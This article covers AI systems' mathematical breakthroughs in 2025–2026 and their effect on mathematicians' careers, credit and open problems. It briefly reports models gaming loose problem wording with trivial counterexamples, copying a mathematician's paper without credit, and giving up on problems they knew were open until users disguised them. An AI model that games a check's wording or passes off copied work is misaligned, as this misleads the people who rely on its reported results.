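# Automated mathematical discovery and the future of the mathematical profession

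## How mathematicians work, earn credit and are paid

Automated mathematical discovery is the use of computer programs to find and prove new mathematical results. Mathematicians have used computers for calculation since the 1940s, but until about 2025 people found nearly all the proofs. In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and in November a mathematician working with one of these systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The change affects mathematicians directly because their profession trains, hires and honours people largely for solving such problems.

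### Theorems, conjectures and proofs

*Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) gives an example from Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, of what the work involves beyond calculation. If someone claims that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard can reject it without a calculator because the product of two odd numbers is never even. That general fact is a theorem, meaning a statement with a proof. Every odd number is one more than an even number, so the two numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their product is 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1, or 2(2ab + a + b) + 1, which is also one more than an even number. This argument covers infinitely many pairs at once, which multiplying examples could not do.

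A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Someone who had multiplied a thousand pairs of odd numbers and seen only odd products, but had no proof, could conjecture that the product of two odd numbers is always odd. Such patterns can fail in later cases. The statement "every odd number above 1 is prime" holds for 3, 5 and 7 but fails for 9, and a single counterexample like this is enough to disprove it. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with a proof or a counterexample.

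Research proofs can run to hundreds of pages, and experts may need months of explanation before they trust one. Authors write them in ordinary prose mixed with formulas and leave out steps that a specialist can supply. A formal proof leaves out nothing. Its author writes it in a language in which a computer can check every step, usually Lean, the most widely used language and program for the purpose. In Lean the theorem about odd numbers reads:

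`theorem odd_mul_odd (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Odd (a * b)`

The proof comes after that line, and a small program at Lean's core accepts it only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. Readers can therefore trust the proof without reading it, but someone still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. If the author had mistakenly defined `Odd` as "divisible by three", Lean would accept a valid proof of a fact about multiples of three. More subtly, a formula copied carelessly from paper can become a different claim because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, making 3 − 5 equal 0.

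A Lean check also doesn't give anyone an understanding of the argument. For Buzzard, understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. This understanding takes talks, surveys, simplified versions and eventually textbooks, and mathematicians have begun to call this work proof digestion.

### A career built on theorems

The American career path is typical enough to represent those elsewhere. A doctoral student spends a year or two on courses and then receives a problem from an adviser. It takes skill to choose a problem that is unsolved, hard enough to count as research, and easy enough to solve within about three years. The solution becomes the thesis and usually the student's first papers. The graduate then takes one or more postdocs, fixed-term research jobs of two or three years each, and a minority go on to a tenure-track post.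 About six years later, the university decides whether to make that post permanent, relying heavily on letters from outside specialists about what the candidate has proved and how hard it was. Universities pay most of these people, largely for teaching. Graduate students and postdocs have no permanent post, and any change in the rules affects them first.

Mathematicians give credit, which they call priority, to whoever proves a result first. Papers in pure mathematics list their authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't indicate who had the idea. A second proof or a clear exposition earns respect but seldom a job. Before a journal accepts a paper, its editor asks one or two specialists to referee it anonymously and without pay, which can take a year for a long paper. Because the profession relies on volunteers to check its work, this system works only while proofs arrive slowly.

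Prizes work the same way. The International Mathematical Union gives up to four Fields Medals every four years, to mathematicians aged 40 or under. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems. Over the next two decades only one was solved, by Grigori Perelman, who declined the money. Buzzard points out that the great problems are named after the people who posed them, such as Riemann, not those who settle them. So asking a good question does bring honour, but often too late to help someone get a job, because a hiring committee cannot know which questions people will still care about in fifty years.

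### Why one measure stood for many goals

In a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, probably the best-known living mathematician, listed reasons why people do mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he doubted that anyone had a complete list, but said this had never mattered much because the goals were "aligned". Whoever solved a hard problem also came to understand something and drew others into a community around it.

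Solving problems became the measure of a mathematician partly because it required other valuable work. To solve a problem that had defeated everyone else, a person had to learn the area thoroughly, usually invent a tool, and then explain the tool to sceptical specialists, whose students went on to use it. A committee could infer all of this from the theorem. The theorem was also easy to judge, because it was either right or wrong and the age of the problem gave outsiders a rough idea of how many people had failed to solve it.

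Proving theorems has never been a perfect measure of how much a mathematician helps the subject. In a 1994 essay, the Fields medallist William Thurston recalled quickly proving a run of dramatic theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) while doing much less to communicate the ideas behind them. Other mathematicians left the area. Thurston had thought that people wanted answers, but concluded that they wanted "personal understanding" more. This is one man's memory of one field, but in this case impressive theorems did not keep the field healthy, even though no machine was involved.

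Earlier automation mostly didn't change how mathematicians judge work. Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that once a laptop can do something, mathematicians reclassify it from mathematics to computation. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in Philadelphia, expects this to continue, with people supplying theories and frameworks, AI supplying technical details, and the meaning of "technical details" widening. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the same medal and announced a move to OpenAI's safety team at the winners' press conference, told Understanding AI that AI would very shortly surpass professionals at what they now do. Tsimerman said people had drawn lines between human and AI work before, first at contest problems and then at research. Events since July have borne out Tsimerman's prediction about proofs, but they are weaker evidence about inventing theories, which Deng expects people to keep doing.

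### What machines did, July 2025 to December 2026

- July 2025: Several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which is a gold-medal score.
- February 2026: In a challenge called First Proof, AI models solved more than half of ten research-level questions within a week, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes.
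- May 2026: A model at OpenAI, one of the AI labs (the companies that build the most advanced models), disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry.
- 19 July 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI lab Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the model Claude Fable.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI published solutions or substantial progress on ten more long-standing problems, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).
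- 8 September 2026: Mathematicians using models from both labs solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the motion of fluids.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 results, almost all of them the work of a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).
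- 26 October 2026: OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture about waves.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge posted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported the same day.
- 23 November 2026: Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains.
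- 24 November 2026: OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4.
- Late November 2026: OpenAI settled what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization.
- 5 December 2026: Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reported that two outside mathematicians had found the solution to another old problem, about circuits, inside the matrix multiplication paper, where OpenAI had overlooked it.

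### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed this problem in 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, no two inputs close to that point give the same output. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are, and a second polynomial map undoes the first.

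Alpöge's counterexample sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which readers can confirm by hand. Within a day people had checked the example in Lean, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had checked it independently in Isabelle, another proof language, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

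The counterexample is easy to check, but finding it looks almost impossible. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao counted 1,299 equations that a general map of this size would have to satisfy, with only 120 adjustable coefficients in each polynomial. He thought a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the answer but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

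Two days after the announcement, Tao could explain much of how the counterexample works. The product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one is a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs collide, meaning that they give the same product. If the linear polynomial shares no root with the quadratic one, a small change to the pair moves the roots only slightly. One can still tell which root belongs to which polynomial, so nearby pairs never collide. Tao fixed the scale of the two polynomials and restricted the cubics to a suitable three-dimensional slice. The remaining pairs form a copy of ordinary three-dimensional space, which gives the counterexample. Tao had no fully satisfying geometric reason for that last step, and the two-dimensional case was still open when he wrote.

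### Local smoothing and matrix multiplication

Ripples from a ring can converge on one point and make a sharp spike there for an instant. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that averaging a wave over a period of time as well as over space removes most of this extra roughness. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean a day later. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it has room for a needle pointing in every direction, and mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025. They had been publishing partial results on these problems for more than thirty years.

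Matrix multiplication is an older problem. The schoolbook way to multiply two matrices, or grids of numbers, of size n by n takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81. The exponent ω is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how researchers slowly lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and how OpenAI then lowered it to 9/4 in October. Human researchers soon re-proved that bound.

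The November paper proves by contradiction that no method can do better. A faster method could be used to repeatedly compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different, eventually shrinking them below the minimum size set by a separate theorem. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the leading complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called the lower bound the bigger shock. He had never expected a proof of any exponent above 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

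The paper also illustrates why people must read formal statements. Its main theorem covers methods that use division, but the Lean version does not, and a person has to compare the two statements to find this gap. Maier judges the gap small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that division can be removed over infinite number systems without changing the exponent.

In July Buzzard still thought a delicate 150-page proof was beyond AI, because language models fill gaps in an argument with plausible text. Lean rejects proofs with such gaps, and by November the labs were routinely using it with their models.

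### Training, prestige, funding and open problems

Advisers deliberately give students the most tractable problems, which are also the ones a model is most likely to solve first. A student can still learn a great deal by working through a solved problem, but a thesis has to contain original work.

Theorems are becoming a weaker basis for prestige because a committee can no longer infer from one what its author knows. Howlett (2026) writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that any one of the summer's AI results could have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months before the Philadelphia congress. In November Yupan Liu, with AI help, proved that quantum proof systems with two messages are as powerful as those with more. Aaronson estimates that as recently as 2025 this would have ranked among the year's top results in complexity theory, but amid the other news he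 had to remind himself that it had happened.

Some mathematicians also fear they could lose funding if the public believes AI can replace them.

The value of open problems is harder to assess, because much of it came from the work people did together before anyone had an answer. Gil Kalai, a combinatorialist, helped to run the polymath projects, sixteen open online collaborations between 2009 and 2021. One of them tried and failed to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says roughly that any two corners of a many-sided solid can be connected by a modest number of steps along its edges. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports the answer, along with AI results on many other questions that Kalai had posed or studied.

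## The Erdős problems: what an open problem is worth

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who owned almost nothing and travelled constantly, staying with friends. He posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements. He offered cash prizes for many of them and paid out of his own pocket. Some prizes were $10 or $25, but he offered thousands of dollars for problems he considered especially hard or important. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that a foundation in Iowa has promised to pay the outstanding prizes. Nobody could live on this money, but other mathematicians could tell from the amount how highly Erdős rated a problem.

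In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems on a website because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom chose the most sensible version of the question. He hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core that could "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". In August 2026 the database listed 652 open problems and 565 solved ones, including those solved by AI.

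### From forgotten papers to new proofs

"Open" on Bloom's site meant only that he knew of no solution, and some of the problems listed as open had already been solved. In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave problem 339 to ChatGPT, which returned a reference to an existing solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Briefly's *AI uncovers solutions to Erdos problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

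Some results that people thought were new also turned out to be in old papers. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics at college before dropping out, spent December 2025 feeding batches of problems to GPT-5.2. The model gave up easily on problems it recognized as open, so they learned to write prompts that made a problem seem easier than it was. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, presenting it as the first that a language model had found entirely by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January the pair had a proof for problem 728, about divisibility, and nobody could find an earlier one.

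Price's best-known result came in April 2026. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with 2, 5, 9 and 21. Each member *a* has the weight 1/(*a* log *a*). Problem 1196, from 1966, is whether the total weight can stay noticeably above 1 when every member is very large. GPT-5.4 Pro proved in less than a page that it can't (Physics World, *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). Specialists had always begun by translating the problem into probability theory, but the model worked directly with the whole numbers. Jared Lichtman of Stanford compared this to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention" (Castelvecchi, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, 2026). Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such proofs, so Barreto helps him find people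 who can.

By early 2026 AI had helped to move about 100 problems into the solved column, according to a Scientific American passage that Human Progress reprints. The figure comes from a public page that Terence Tao started, and it covers very different kinds of help:

- Literature search, in which a model finds a proof that already exists. Most of the early cases were of this kind.
- Assembly, in which a model combines known theorems into a new or better solution, often in conversation with a person.
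- An original proof with little human input. At that time there were at least two.

Translating an existing proof into Lean doesn't add to the number solved.

Claims that an Erdős problem has been solved need careful checking. In May a team at Google DeepMind announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom found, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, that the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Whether it had resolved a fifth depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two were still open because the agent had proved only some parts or a variant.

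Adamczewski and Bloom add that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and were solved with small changes to well-known techniques. They name three exceptions, all famous in their fields and the subject of many papers. One is problem 90, the unit distance conjecture.

### The unit distance conjecture

How many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n, because almost every point has a neighbour to its right and another above it.

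In 1946 Erdős noticed that a grid can contain more pairs of points one unit apart if the unit is longer than one grid step. With a unit of five steps, a point far from the edge has twelve partners instead of four, because moves of (5, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3), with their reflections and rotations, all have length five. Other lengths allow still more moves, and the best choice gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. As n grows, the exponent falls extremely slowly towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof and raised this to $500 in 1995 (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). The best proven upper limit, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

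In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ can be 0.014. This is small, and the new arrangements overtake the grid only when n is far too large for anyone to draw them. But 0.014 doesn't shrink as n grows, so the conjecture is false.

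The grid falls short because of the sizes of certain primes. We can write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. In this number system some primes split into two factors, as 5 does into (2 + i)(2 − i). Choosing one factor or the other from each such prime produces moves of equal length in different directions, so each extra prime doubles the number of directions. But each extra prime is also bigger than the last, so the grid has to grow much faster than the number of directions.

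The counterexample keeps a fixed list of primes and changes the number system. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shortened version that people have checked.

1. Replace the numbers a + bi with a larger system whose members need 2d whole-number coordinates instead of two. A suitable prime now splits into d pairs of factors, so a single prime offers 2^d choices.
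2. Picture each number as a point in d planes at once. The choices lead to moves that have length one in every plane. Some choices don't correspond to an actual number, but a long enough list of primes makes up for the loss.
3. Keep one plane and discard the others. The moves still have length one there, and no two points land on the same spot.
4. Let d grow. In most families of number systems the number of points needed would now outrun the number of moves. Work by Golod and Shafarevich from the 1960s supplies an endless tower of systems in which it does not. The number of points grows like A^d and the number of moves like B^d, with A and B fixed, so the moves are always at least a fixed power of the points.

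Outside mathematicians were impressed, with reservations. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, "without any hesitation". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result the first from an autonomous AI that he found "exciting in itself". According to The Decoder, Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the result was a disproof, and even less surprised when he saw the construction. Several of the experts told OpenAI or Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that a proof of the conjecture would have been much richer mathematically.

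Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of the nine who wrote the companion paper, expressed the sharpest reservation. Live in the Future quotes her belief that the same nine would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had already tried using number systems of limited degree. He thought that letting the degree grow was "very scary" because it often fails. So the necessary ideas were known and one expert had come close, but most people believed the conjecture and had little reason to spend months trying to disprove it.

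Within about a week, four mathematicians, Bloom among them, adapted the method to a version of another Erdős problem, the sum-product conjecture. It holds that any set of n numbers must give either nearly n² different sums of two members or nearly n² different products. Evenly spaced numbers such as 1, 2, 3, 4 give few sums but many products, while powers such as 1, 2, 4, 8 give many sums but few products. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts are smaller than the conjecture allows. The case of whole numbers stayed open.

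### Counting the failures

If a company announces ten solutions, it matters a lot whether its model tried twelve problems or a thousand. Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements that omit this number "a numerator without a denominator". Readers usually don't learn how much the failures cost or how much people steered the model, either.

Success rates have varied enormously where the number of problems attempted is known. A database of attempts on Erdős problems in early 2026 showed a success rate of one to two per cent, with most successes on the easier problems, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's October release resolved 372 of about 4,000 problems, wholly or in part, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and got candidate solutions to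 about 60 per cent, at a median cost of under two dollars per attempt. They checked those answers only with other runs of the models, and some answers exploited careless wording, for instance by offering a single-point graph as a counterexample. Still, much of the gap probably comes from the choice of problems, since a recent conjecture may never have had a serious attempt, while some Erdős problems have had dozens.

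The rates also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 Bloom picked the most interesting and difficult open Erdős problems for a test by the research group Epoch AI, which turned them into 68 formal conjectures. With a budget of $300 for each, GPT-6 Astra solved three per cent and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release that month.

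The most careful comparison is First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians at American universities. Its first batch of questions, in February, was informal. Anyone could enter, nobody graded the answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that for some questions people had picked the best of a few attempts to submit. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter second round. Mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of at most eight pages that had never been made public. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Thirty specialists then refereed the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

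Across four systems, seven of the ten questions received at least one passing answer, meaning one that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Each system's attempt at a question cost between $8 and $951. *ProofCouncil*, software that calls a model many times and checks its work, passed six of the nine questions that *ProofCouncil* (2026) analyses, and single queries to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at about $12 each, passed four.

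The failures didn't match how difficult people found the questions. One question about random processes had taken a group of experts four to five weeks, and a system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees. Larry Guth of MIT had needed about two weeks of part-time work for a question in geometry, but no system made substantial progress on it. Models did best when a question resembled a published result. Richard Schwartz contributed one question, and several answers to it followed a paper of his, down to his labels for points, without crediting him. The referees thought a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

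A third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages and negative marks for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and other models, solved nine of the ten questions for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36 in total, and every question was solved by at least one system. A system built on a freely downloadable model solved none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because both the questions and the marking had changed, but together they leave little doubt that models can do research-level work, even when results are not selectively reported.

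First Proof is still an easier test than an open problem in one respect, because every question had a short solution that somebody had already found. Someone who works on an open problem doesn't know that such a solution exists, and may spend years on a question that current methods can't answer.

### What mathematicians use open problems for

That uncertainty was part of what made open problems useful. If good mathematicians had failed at a problem for fifty years, a solution was evidence of a new idea. This evidence was never conclusive, since a problem could also stay open because nobody had cared about it, and machines have made it much weaker. A model can try methods from distant fields, keep going after a person would give up, and may find a combination that was available all along. Jenne and colleagues had a model classify the counterexamples from their first two rounds that had passed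 the model's check. It judged about 60 per cent to be examples that a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try, and the rest to be standard constructions.

But human mathematicians also combine known ideas, and colleagues have often called the result original. Arul Shankar, who also co-wrote the companion paper, credited the model behind the unit distance result with "original ingenious ideas". Adamczewski and Bloom take a middle position, arguing that even a famous problem may be solved by a small overlooked change, and that experts can need time to tell this from a real advance. Whether the method solves other problems is a more useful test than the age of the problem. The unit distance construction passed that test within a week, but most of the solutions to obscure Erdős problems have not passed it.

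A problem that remains open after a serious machine search marks the limits of known methods better than it did before. Bloom's plan for his website depended on this kind of sifting. But the problem may not stay open for long, as the fate of his 68 hardest conjectures showed, and nobody can build a ten-year research programme around a problem that might be solved within months.

Open problems also give people practice, and they can still do so after a machine has solved them. Tao (2026) recalls in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that he came to understand Jean Bourgain's thinking by fighting through his difficult papers, so struggling with a finished proof can teach a great deal. But the student loses the chance to be first, which kept many people working. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". Wouter van Doorn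 is still motivated because his salary doesn't depend on theorems. He works in customer service, solves Erdős problems in his spare time, and compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and wouldn't hire a machine to do it.

Solutions are also a less reliable sign of ability than they were. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes crediting only the parts of a paper that standard AI tools can't reproduce, such as the choice of problem or a decisive reformulation. Anything the tools can reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. This would stop people from getting credit for a good prompt, but it would also deny credit to someone who spent a year on a proof by hand that a model released the following month could produce in an hour. A committee would have to decide which date's tools to use for the comparison. The uneven First Proof results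 suggest that it would also have to run them, because experts can't reliably predict which problems a model can solve.

The last use of an open problem is to bring together people who would otherwise not have met. In November 2025 van Doorn posted progress on problem 1102, Tao objected, and the two argued until Tao agreed that the proof worked. Such meetings require an open problem, but it doesn't have to stay open for long, and van Doorn says that more people now write to him with ideas than before. Keeping experts involved is harder. Tao has since stepped back from the Erdős community to get other work done, and he notes that the database contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has offered to check.

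A machine solution can also raise a better question than the one it answered. Before May 2026, most specialists believed they knew the exponent for unit distances and lacked only a proof. After the disproof, they knew only that it lay between 1.014 and 4/3, and they had no strong reason to favour any value in that range.

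## The Navier–Stokes dispute: who gets the credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Until September 2026, nobody knew whether the equations could break down. A fluid that starts out moving smoothly might go on doing so for ever, or its speed somewhere might grow without limit within a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or a blow-up. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so at a singularity the equations no longer describe it. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but his proof left open whether they stay smooth.

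The main equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

The left side is the parcel's acceleration, where u is the velocity. On the right, νΔu is friction, which evens out differences in speed; −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low; and f is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller's thrust. A second equation is the condition that the fluid can't be compressed.

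Friction works against a blow-up, but a limited supply of energy doesn't rule one out. If a swirl shrinks to a tenth of its width and moves ten times as fast, its energy per unit of volume rises a hundredfold but its volume falls a thousandfold, so its total energy falls to a tenth. The next such step can take a hundredth of the time, so infinitely many steps could fit into a finite time. Nobody knew whether the equations ever let a fluid move like this.

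### Forcing and the wording of the prize

In the official description that Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote for the Clay Mathematics Institute, a solver can prove any one of four statements. In A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in endless space (A) or in space that repeats like wallpaper (B). In C and D, a fluid can break down in those same two settings, and an outside force f, which mathematicians call "forcing", is allowed.

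The official description requires f to be smooth because the problem would be easy if any force were allowed. One could write down a motion that blows up, put it into the equation, and define f as whatever makes the two sides balance. A force made this way usually blows up too, so the singularity comes from the force and not from the fluid. With a smooth f, the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction still become enormous as the fluid speeds up, but they have to cancel so exactly that what remains is smooth.

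Many specialists had pictured the problem without forcing, a part of it that Scientific American described as often ignored. The full rules of the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022) require a complete solution to a problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description", and for Navier–Stokes they allow an answer in either direction. A forced singularity therefore fits the wording. But proving statement C does not disprove statement A, because a fluid could break down under certain smooth forces and still never break down when left alone. The unforced case remains open.

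### The announcement and the work behind it

On 8 September OpenAI released a proof of statements C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an example in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches "like spaghetti" until its speed becomes infinite, while the fluid's energy stays finite.

An internal model, more capable than any OpenAI had released, found the proof. The company ran many copies of it as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Staff gave some groups statements A and B, gave others C and D, and also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force. Staff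 then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler proof, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

The written proof is 166 pages long and the Lean version is 616,000 lines, according to Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

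Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the human work behind the result. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalls that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes had a singularity. Opinion began to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blow-up for the Euler equations in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Most researchers then followed their approach of using computers to simulate a blow-up and bound the errors.

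Luis Martínez-Zoroa, Córdoba's doctoral student, took a different route in his 2021 dissertation. Working by hand, he and Córdoba combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, into a solution with a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations. But the combined force was not smooth, so the method fell short of what the Clay problem requires.

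Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to close this gap for the Euler equations. They published about twelve hours before OpenAI. They also believed they had found a singularity for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, but did not publish it because the Lean check had not finished.

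OpenAI's paper cites Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to theirs. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he was very happy for Buckmaster, though "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

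### The Clay Mathematics Institute's position

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the Institute considers a solution only after its author has published it in an approved outlet, two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians worldwide generally accept it. The Institute can't award a prize for Navier–Stokes before September 2028, and journal delays could push that date back.

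On 11 September the Institute described the problem as "apparently" settled, and said it would evaluate the solution and assign credit under its rules. It still listed the problem as "Active" on 23 November and had awarded nothing, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. But nobody can submit a solution directly to the Institute, so OpenAI's decision doesn't determine whom the Institute will credit.

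### What both sides agree on

The two accounts match on most of the dates. Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge had their Euler result on 15 August and had checked it in Lean by 22 August. They then worked to make the proof readable, because Buckmaster considered the first version the most horrendous proof he had ever read. OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. OpenAI later realized that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved a Millennium problem. On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge were confident in their work and would post it shortly. OpenAI's agents finished two days later. On 6 September Buckmaster spoke twice with Bubeck and a colleague about coordinating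 the releases, but they reached no agreement. Buckmaster published the Euler result and a statement about the calls just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI published the next day.

OpenAI recognizes that the pair were first on the Euler equations with forcing, but claims credit for Navier–Stokes. It also acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote, "we were curious if ours could do it too".

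### What they dispute

The most serious question is whether the pair's unpublished ideas reached OpenAI. According to Live Science, Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI's use of the word "forced" to describe its result was "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was using that approach. He said Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. But he wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used their data, and was not accusing anyone.

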